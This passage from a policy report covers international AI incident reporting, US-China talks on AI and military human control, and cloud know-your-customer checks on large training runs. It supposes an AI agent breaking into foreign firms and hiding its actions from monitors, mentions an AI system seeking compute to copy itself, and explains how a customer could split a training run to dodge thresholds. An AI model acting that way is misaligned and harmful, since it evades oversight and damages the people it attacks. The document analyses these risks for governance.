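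Thresholds can also be too high or too vague. California's figures of more than 50 people or $1 billion are clear, but Gomez and colleagues note that a breach affecting 10,000 users could fall well below both. The EU's category of breaches of fundamental rights is too vague, because a developer would first have to list every relevant obligation and then work out what a breach would look like in its own data. The EU's rules for banks use measures that a company can check, such as whether an incident affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or reaches two member states.

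### Which incidents other governments should hear about

Most incidents don't need a foreign government's attention. Gomez and colleagues, mainly from the non-profit Arcadia Impact, developed eight criteria for sorting incidents into three groups. Some call for escalation, where governments need to coordinate their response, and others call for an alert, where they share information or offer help. The rest need no international action.

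The first step in the assessment is to determine whether AI helped cause the incident and whether an exclusion applies, such as one for military uses. Three kinds of event then lead straight to escalation, even if no one has been harmed: a model helping with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. This approach is based on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox.

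For anything else, assessors check whether earlier incidents had the same cause, and if so judge them as a group. They rate the harm on a five-level scale, and ask whether containing it requires other countries' help and whether the incident will do permanent damage abroad. Finally, they consider near misses, which can reveal a fault that also exists in other systems.

The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, including a state-backed espionage campaign that used AI, two led to alerts, and three led to no action, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The test was small, and the researchers applied criteria they had designed themselves, but the hard cases are informative. At its peak, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour. No single image was serious enough for escalation, so the researchers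 caught the problem only by applying the grouping rule.

Deciding when to alert other governments was even harder for psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has reported that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because this harm is continuous and occurs everywhere, a rule based on cross-border harm would trigger alerts either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a baseline rate and alerting governments when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud.

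The severity scale also had no good descriptors for distress or loss of dignity. This supports part of the case that safety norms are easier to share. Governments can count deaths and hours without electricity in the same way, but to count cases of emotional dependence, they would first have to agree on what it is. A reporting system built around harms that are easy to define will therefore overlook some real injuries.

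Even good criteria can only be applied by someone who has the facts. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado stress that it must be clear who holds which data at each point, or nobody will be able to tell that a trigger applies. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists late detection among the main problems, along with inconsistent definitions and weak incentives to disclose.

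### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to hold such talks again, according to CCTV News. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI discussions were part of wider trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called these discussions the countries' first dialogue on AI, although the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva.

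Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). But according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), he said on 21 September that both sides had agreed to a hotline or "incident line".

In public, Trump was much less interested in new rules. On 24 September, before his summit with Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). After the summit, the two governments nevertheless announced that they would set up a channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. The American one refers to "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands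 for the administration's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to AI incidents. Both governments also promised another round of the dialogue, to be held in November according to the Chinese statement.

The agreement specifies which country would receive an alert, but little else. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that by mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already operating, but Bessent, describing it on 10 November, spoke only of an agreement to establish it.

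The November dialogue was supposed to fill in the details. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, reports that negotiators had run out of time in September and addresses most of what was missing. It proposes that the two sides define what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should happen if a government doesn't report one. Bessent also expected the talks to cover methods of testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

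By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or produced anything. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Xi called for more communication to prevent AI safety risks, but it doesn't mention the channel. Bessent's comments the next day, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), were about military decisions. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as set for that month. In it, Gilad Abiri calls the channel a good first step but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

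### The Security Council hears from the companies

On 23 September, the day before the Washington summit, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Roytburg reports that both asked governments for shared rules.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, followed by a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. He also said his company had slowed its own AI development before and would do so again.

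Washington and Beijing started with the last item on Amodei's list, warning each other about AI incidents. This makes sense because governments can exchange warnings without letting foreign inspectors into their data centres. However, neither can tell whether the other has left something out.

Other speakers worried about who would benefit from safety rules. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that such measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a 29-country body that China launched in July with no major Western democracy among its members. Warnings are also of limited use to victims who can't get the tools to act on them. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that when OpenAI's models broke into his company, his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself,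 but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

A global system also lacks American support. Trump had told the General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. So for now, a channel between two governments is probably easier to set up than a global one.

### A break-in in three countries

Suppose a Californian company's AI agent breaks into a hospital supplier in Germany, a shipping firm in China and a bank in a third country that has no AI incident law. It copies files and locks some accounts, but injures nobody. The company sells the agent's underlying model in Europe and has signed the EU code. It discovers the break-ins in its logs on day 20.

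California might never receive a report. The damage is far below the $1 billion threshold, and loss of control counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. If the agent hid its actions from the company's monitors in a way that indicated a higher catastrophic risk, the deception rule could apply, and the company would have to report to the state's emergency office by day 35. That office may pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

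The EU would probably find out sooner. If the intrusion counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has to tell the AI Office by day 25, and German authorities could then warn the supplier.

Washington can't use the US-China channel to warn Beijing until it knows about the incident, and no federal AI law requires the company to report it. Even once they knew, officials would have no published threshold for deciding whether the incident was serious enough to warrant a warning. The Chinese shipping firm may notice the break-in on day 3, and would then have four hours to report it. Beijing would then know that someone had attacked a Chinese company from American servers, more than two weeks before the American developer knew that its own agent was responsible.

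The bank in the third country depends on the company's goodwill. It might get an email to a public inbox, as Australia did.

Incidents are therefore detected late, and companies may then delay telling the US government or not tell it at all. Better monitoring could speed up detection, but reliable reporting needs a rule that companies must tell the federal government about serious incidents abroad. Without that rule, the channel with Beijing depends on voluntary reports.

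The Arcadia criteria would handle this case better than SB 53 does, because other governments would hear about the incident whether or not the developer had lost control of the agent. If it had, the incident would be escalated immediately. If the company argued that the agent had merely followed a badly written instruction, assessors could still group the three break-ins because they had the same cause, and would probably issue an alert.

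A quick warning matters most for China, because Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends using a technical channel, set up in advance, before anyone publicly blames a foreign party. The two sides could use it to exchange limited evidence and clarify their intentions. In this example, an American official could send the times of the break-ins and the addresses of the servers involved, so that Chinese engineers could check their own logs for matches and block the agent.

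### Will governments report what embarrasses them?

A sceptic would expect governments to keep quiet about their worst incidents. Admitting that a company has lost control of a model is humiliating and may show a rival how capable the model is. The rival may also use the admission against the government that made it. Bessent said on 20 November that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, and Beijing is unlikely to want to give him examples.

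The 1986 Chernobyl accident supports the sceptic to some extent. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about it until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. But secrecy didn't work, and within five months governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union signed.

Whether a government is better off staying silent about an AI incident depends largely on how likely a rival is to find out anyway. Suppose reporting the incident would do the government 2 units of harm through embarrassment, while it would suffer 10 units if the rival discovered the incident alone and took it for an attack. If there is a 30% chance of that, the expected harm from silence is 3 units, so reporting is better. For an incident inside a laboratory, the chance might be only 5%, which reduces the expected harm from silence to 0.5 units, so the government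 would not report it.

Governments will therefore probably use the channel to report incidents that have already crossed the border, but few of the near misses from which both countries could learn the most. Aviation avoids this problem by conducting investigations to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, but rival governments would find it hard to promise each other the same.

A government can sometimes warn others about an attack and help stop it without revealing how the AI model was built. But the victims may need to know which software flaw the agent used, and an intelligence service might prefer to keep that flaw secret for its own use. A government could also claim that a deliberate attack was a malfunction, so those receiving the warning need evidence they can check.

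Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and Chinese governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Small incidents would be a sensible place to start, since a government risks little by admitting them and each side could compare the other's warnings with its own records.

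## Keeping humans in control of nuclear and military decisions

Governments have also discussed which decisions AI should never make alone, because a warning through the US-China channel for AI incidents would come too late if a computer had already ordered a counterattack. In 2024 the United States and China publicly agreed on a narrow version of this norm, that only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The wide version is that humans decide on any major military action, which might include an air strike, a naval blockade or a large cyberattack. In November 2026 an American official announced that the two countries had agreed on this version too, but the Chinese government's account doesn't confirm it.

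### A war that neither side wants

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. A computer programmed to retaliate whenever the satellites reported a launch would have started a nuclear war.

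Two automated systems could also escalate a crisis by reacting to each other. Suppose country B moves missile launchers for an exercise, and country A's system detects the movement and raises A's alert level. B's system classifies the higher alert as preparation for an attack and disperses B's bombers, which A's system then treats as confirmation that B is preparing to attack. All this could happen before anyone had told either country's defence minister.

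Neither country can remove the danger alone. Suppose each has an automatic launch system with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a war by mistake. Over 50 years, the chance of an accidental war is about 10%. If only one country replaces its system with a human who never makes mistakes, the chance is still about 5%, because the other country's system may fire by mistake.

The two countries also give up little by following the narrow norm. The main reason to automate a launch is speed, but both have nuclear forces that would be hard to destroy in a first strike, such as submarines, so neither has to retaliate within minutes. This complicates the idea that governments agree on safety because failing to coordinate would be so harmful. An accidental nuclear war would be catastrophic, but each government already has good reasons of its own to keep humans in charge. An agreement mainly reassures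 each that it doesn't need to automate just because the other might.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting included this statement and a more general call to develop military AI prudently. The leaders didn't define human control or set up any way to verify it.

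Xi's talks on AI with Biden's successor, Donald Trump, began less promisingly. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump confirmed that AI guardrails had been on the agenda. The Next Web judged this more a procedural signal than a substantive announcement. In September he rejected working with Xi on governing AI, saying it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

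Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, and called it one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major operation "without a human being involved". These are different rules, because choosing which of ten incoming drones to shoot down first is a military decision but probably not a "major" action. Requiring human involvement is also weaker than requiring human control.

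The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't match. It reports that Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions or present human control as something the two leaders agreed on. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, so it doesn't leave out agreements as a rule. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) quotes Xi using nearly the same words earlier, at the White House in September, about AI development in general.

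Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC News after the meeting that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what that level was, he replied that they hadn't gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report that cites Reuters. It isn't clear whether he meant the military agreement that Bessent described.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no time frame, Reuters reports in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration would have been a natural place to promise human control over nuclear launches, but AI isn't among the main points that Croucher (2026) lists in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace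 declaration*. At his press conference the next day, Trump offered few other results, according to Ordoñez (2026) in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but unlike the 2024 understanding, the Shenzhen one does not yet have wording that both governments have published. The two leaders could fix that in December, when Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

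### What counts as a human decision?

Even a jointly published sentence would leave difficult cases unresolved. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second might appear on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away, which gives the crew about 80 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second, they have 25 seconds. If a dozen arrive together, no officer can assess each one, so navies have defences that can choose targets and fire automatically. A norm that required a human to make every military decision would ban these defences, and no major navy would accept that.

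Governments could more plausibly agree that a human must turn on the automatic mode, limit it to a certain area, period and type of target, and be able to turn it off. This works well against missiles, which have nobody on board, but is much riskier if the system can also shoot at crewed aircraft or strike the missiles' launch site, because a single mistake could then start a war.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the system classified the plane as an incoming missile. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to trust the system. The shooting would have complied with a rule requiring human involvement.

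Suppose an officer receives 400 recommended targets in an eight-hour shift, and 5% of them are wrong. The officer has 72 seconds for each, and approving them all would let through 20 mistakes. One way to test whether the officer is checking carefully is to include targets known to be wrong in an exercise and count how many the officer rejects. This is a better test than the overall rejection rate, which would be low even for a careful officer if the system were very accurate. To pass, officers need enough time and some information that doesn't come from the system they are checking.

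An AI that only gives advice can still influence a decision to use nuclear weapons. An early-warning system might detect every real nuclear attack but also raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If real attacks happen on one day in 100,000, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. A president who hears only that the system is 99.9% accurate might think an alarm means missiles are almost certainly on their way. The president would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be acting on a belief formed from the machine's alarm, and perhaps choosing from options the machine wrote.

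The understanding between Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but doesn't mention the advice behind it. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. If the two governments added "informing" to their shared norm, they could require, for example, that trained staff check the raw sensor data before an AI-generated warning reaches a leader.

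### Agreement weakens as the norm widens

UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, show how much harder it is to agree on the wide norm. Governments have held these talks in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019 they adopted 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons, but they haven't agreed on binding rules. The expert group running the talks had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, but that is still some way from negotiating one.

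Many countries want to go faster. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons. Russia voted against the resolution, while the United States voted in favour but opposed a similar one a year later. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain endorsed its principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

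Governments also define the problem differently. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, humans couldn't stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would change little. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation.

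The wide norm is harder to agree on mainly because armies would have to give up more. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can find its target without a pilot has an advantage. Letting AI launch nuclear weapons offers no comparable advantage. The narrow norm also doesn't change the balance of nuclear forces. China accepted it in 2024 but rejects three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, as Reuters notes.

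The comparison isn't entirely fair, because any of the many countries in the Geneva talks can block a consensus, while the 2024 understanding needed only two countries to agree. But the pattern also appears between Washington and Beijing alone. They published matching statements about nuclear weapons, but only Washington has announced an agreement about major military actions, and they have no common definition of an autonomous weapon.

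### Sharing the norm without sharing the ethics

Human control over military decisions is a safety norm because it protects people from accidental war, but it can also be an ethics rule based on the belief that machines should never decide who dies. Many campaigners against autonomous weapons argue that a computer can't understand the value of a life, so being killed by one violates the victim's dignity even if a soldier would also have fired.

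Washington and Beijing can accept the norm without agreeing about dignity, because neither wants a software error to destroy its capital. Leaders also have a more selfish reason to accept it, since a machine that can launch missiles by itself takes power away from them. That probably matters a great deal to the Chinese Communist Party, which insists on commanding the armed forces itself. Rivalry doesn't prevent this kind of agreement. In the same interview, Bessent said that competition over AI wouldn't affect the understanding and that American companies had to keep their lead.

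The safety argument for human control would be weaker if machines made fewer mistakes than people. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing. If AI became clearly more reliable than officers, a government that cared only about accidents might let it make more decisions, while one with moral objections would not. Safety is an easier basis for agreement than ethics, but it is therefore possibly a less durable one. The safety argument should last longer for nuclear weapons, because there have been far too few real nuclear crises to show that a machine would handle them well.

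### Can anyone check who decided?

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer or a program would give the order to fire. Even if a government let inspectors see its command system, it could later remove the human with a software update, so a sceptic would conclude that a promise to keep humans in control is worthless.

The difficulty of checking compliance matters less for nuclear weapons, because a government that secretly let AI launch its missiles would mainly endanger itself. The exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation. The system could pass on launch orders if the leadership was dead, though it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. In theory, a government has little reason to hide such a system, because it deters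 only enemies who know about it. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so governments can't rely entirely on each other's self-interest.

Governments can still learn something about each other without inspections. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Officers who speak regularly can explain who has to approve an attack and how they handle a suspected false alarm. These conversations wouldn't expose a determined liar, but they could stop one side from automating its forces because it wrongly believed the other already had.

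The objection is much stronger against the wide norm. From the outside, a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one with a remote pilot, and an army that secretly does without the pilots may win more battles. Armies therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and unless verification improves a good deal, they will probably keep humans in charge only where doing so puts them at little disadvantage on the battlefield.

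## Checking who rents large amounts of cloud computing, and securing models

A developer can't easily hide a frontier training run from the company that owns the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that performing 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, assuming each chip does about half as much useful work as those in the earlier example. A developer without that many chips has to rent them, so governments could require cloud providers to identify their largest customers. Providers also store many of the most capable models, so a second possible norm is to require both providers and developers to protect model weights from theft.

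### What a cloud provider can see and do

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for providers: securing the systems that models run on, keeping records of who used how much computing power, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules by cutting off customers who break them. Airlines already do similar work for governments by recording who is on board, checking passengers' identities and refusing to let some people fly.

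Providers already keep most of the necessary records because they use them for billing. Verifying a customer's claims takes more work, because providers have to compare them with what the machines are doing. Enforcement is the most delicate role because it lets one company stop another's business, so it needs clear rules and a way to appeal.

A cloud provider can learn a lot about a customer's computing without reading the customer's data. It charges by the hour for each chip, so it can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the hours of use to get an upper limit on the operations the customer performed. Power use and network traffic give clues about whether the customer trained one large model or 20 small ones, which the total doesn't show. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between them and little to or from the internet.

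| Information | What it tells the provider | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered and hours used | The most computing power the customer could have used | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Yes, but the work becomes slower or more expensive |
| Name, payment details and internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
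| Code, training data and test results | What the model is for and how dangerous it might be | The provider normally can't see these |

The clues are not fully reliable. In one experiment, classifiers recognised which of ten kinds of AI model a job involved with 95% accuracy, but researchers in this field have mostly tested jobs they ran themselves under controlled conditions. Even a 5% error rate could be too high, because a provider whose 1,000 largest jobs included 10 frontier training runs would wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990.

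The last row of the table shows the most serious limit. A cloud provider can tell that a customer trained a very large model, but not whether the customer tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. Some newer chips have a sealed-off area that could let a customer prove it ran a certain test without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this method for everyday use.

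Providers are also poorly placed to monitor the largest developers, because they have little reason to report themselves or partners they profit from. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties to the companies that supply their chips. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for such cases. Customer checks are more useful for finding developers that regulators don't know about.

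### A customer check, step by step

Banks have long used know-your-customer checks against money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts the idea to computing power. If a company asked a provider for 60,000 chips, for example, the provider would check who the company is.

The provider first establishes Northlake's identity. It asks for proof of incorporation, the directors' names, a tax number and the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company). It then checks the answers against government registers, because Northlake might be a shell company for somebody on a sanctions list. Egan and Heim mention that a customer could also be an AI system trying to get more computing power so that it can copy itself. Requiring customers to be real legal entities would make this harder.

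The provider then works out whether Northlake will cross the threshold for a full check. This is easy if the contract specifies 60,000 chips for three months. Other customers may add a few thousand chips at a time, so the provider has to keep a running total and begin the check before they reach the threshold.

Next, the provider keeps a record of Northlake's documents, its stated purpose and the computing power it uses. If a model causes harm a year later, investigators can use the record to find out who trained it.

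Cloud providers would report to the government only the minority of customers who fit a high-risk profile, for instance because their funding is unclear or they want far more computing power than today's leading models need.

Finally, the provider may have to refuse service. This is an advantage of cloud computing over chip sales, because a provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, while a government can't recall an exported chip.

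The experience of banks is only partly encouraging. American regulators didn't enforce reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers also learned to split large cash payments to keep each one below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring.

### Splitting one training run among three countries

Cloud customers can evade a check even more easily if only one country requires it, because they can rent from a provider in another country. They can also rent through a subsidiary whose name and address raise no suspicion.

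A third option is to split the job. Suppose countries A, B and C require providers to report any customer that performs more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Northlake wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which takes 60,000 chips 108 days. It trains the model in A for 36 days, copies the unfinished weights to B, trains there for another 36 days, and finishes in C. Each provider sees only 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so none of them reports Northlake.

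If the three countries compared records, they would find the full 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. But if C refused, A and B could account for only 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is below the threshold. This is a weakest-link problem, because one country's refusal is enough to hide the run from the other two.

A threshold that also included computing speed would help. Any provider that saw Northlake using 60,000 connected chips could calculate that it would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, and start the check immediately. Northlake could avoid this by renting 20,000 chips at a time, but the run would then take 324 days, a long delay for a company racing competitors. It could also use 20,000 chips in each country at once, though training across such distances has usually been slow. Better methods for distributed training would make this evasion more attractive.

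Larger training runs are harder to split among providers. A developer training a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each, and Heim and colleagues doubt that it could find that many with enough chips.

Comparing records works only if somebody notices that Northlake in A and Southlake in B have the same owner. Providers could exchange customer information directly, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this among competitors. Governments already coordinate customer checks at banks through the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989. It sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that don't meet them. The United States and China are both members, so they already accept the principle of customer checks in one industry.

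### From a proposal about hackers to a rule about China

The American government has made two main attempts to regulate who can use advanced chips remotely. The first began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report transactions that "could result in the training of a large AI model" with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had similar duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on rule to implement the AI Executive Order* adds that providers would have had to keep records for two years.

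The proposal left out American customers, although a model trained by an American could be just as dangerous as one trained by a foreigner. It also never became a settled norm. AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as not enacted.

The second attempt took effect on 19 November 2026 and has a different aim. Since 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could therefore rent them from a data centre in Malaysia.

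The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes much of this gap. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company can't get around the rule through a subsidiary in Singapore, because data centres and exporters have to investigate who owns their customers.

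The rule also applies when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer long after buying the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip speed. An H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a job within a single provider. A customer could apparently still do so by renting from several unconnected data centres.

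Washington is also putting pressure on other governments. The rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, though it exempts companies with American parents if they meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to more chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) makes certain chip exports to China conditional on the recipient using "rigorous" customer checks to keep out unauthorised remote users. If customer checks spread this way, that will be weak evidence of a shared norm, because many governments will have adopted them to keep their supply of chips.

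The EU's AI Act puts duties on a model's developer, not on the company that rents out the chips. The EU's NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity, and a British bill with similar aims was going through Parliament in March 2026, according to the American think tank Atlantic Council (2026). The EU also makes owners of larger data centres report their energy use, so regulators also learn where many of the machines are. China's Cybersecurity Law requires users of many internet services to give their real names. These rules could supply parts of a customer check, but none requires a provider to add up a customer's computing power and report a large training run.

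### A safety check or an export control?

Suppose a data centre in Norway has two new customers. A Chinese company wants 1,000 H100s to improve a translation app. A company from a country without a US arms embargo wants 60,000 and won't say who is paying. The November rule requires a licence because of the first customer but not the second. A check designed for safety would instead cover only the second customer, since the first customer's 1,000 H100s would need almost 15 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

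The bureau cites reasons that sound like safety concerns, including the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, but its remedy is to limit the computing power available to companies from certain countries. Beijing can't be expected to join a rule meant to hold back its own companies, however much it fears terrorists using a powerful model. It also has reason to suspect that a joint customer check would give Washington a list of Chinese companies' projects.

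Governments could still pursue the same safety goal if each required its own cloud providers to check every very large customer, whatever its nationality, and kept the records in its own country. They would only need to agree on how large a customer must be to trigger a check and what providers should ask, and warn each other about customers that use false identities or appear to be splitting a job to stay under the threshold. Such a rule would fit well in the protocol that the United States and China have discussed for keeping advanced models away from terrorists, because a group that had stolen a model's weights would need chips to run them.

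### Privacy, cost and rival clouds

The 2024 proposal drew several objections that would also apply to a shared norm. In *Cloud Wars*, Blue and Shankar (2024) warned that it could put American providers in conflict with European data protection law. They also said that checking identities would be enormously expensive because an estimated 2.3 billion people use personal cloud services.

This objection is strong against checking every foreign customer but much weaker against checking the few that rent tens of thousands of chips. European data protection law protects people and places fewer limits on information about companies. Some conflict would remain, because a check still collects the birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of a company's owners, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues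 therefore suggest that a provider could report a European customer to that customer's own government, which would pass on only what the two governments had agreed to exchange.

Customers also have reason to worry about what a government would do with the information. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and China's intelligence law requires companies to assist the state when asked. A narrow check can limit what providers collect, but a government could still ask for more later, whatever the threshold.

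The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, called customer checks "costly, burdensome" and ineffective against the misuse of rented servers. It was commenting on rules meant to catch hackers, who need only a few machines and can easily use false names. For a frontier training run, checks would add little to the cost. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 60,000 of them for 90 days cost about $259 million, and a $100,000 investigation of the customer would add less than 0.04%. It is less certain that the checks would work. Blue and Shankar note that 95–98% of the alerts from banks' anti-money-laundering systems are false, and that evaders can learn exactly what to avoid from a precise public threshold.

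The objection about rival clouds is harder to answer. American and Chinese providers compete directly in places such as South Africa, where Alibaba opened data centres four months before Google did. Blue and Shankar fear that foreign companies will see American checks as a first step towards controlling them and choose Chinese providers instead. The US government would then also see less of how those companies use computing. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers partly because it would reduce this visibility, since cloud providers cannot monitor or cut off a company that has its own chips.

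Nobody knows how many customers would leave, and Heim and colleagues call for research on how readily companies move to avoid oversight. But the objection applies mainly to one country acting alone. If Alibaba had to ask the same questions as Google, a customer would gain nothing by switching, which is a good argument for making the rule international. The November rule makes an international rule harder to achieve, because it gives Chinese providers a commercial reason to advertise that they don't follow American rules.

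### Protecting model weights from theft

Customer checks and tests before release are of little use if someone can steal the finished model, because the thief could use it as freely as if the developer had published its weights.

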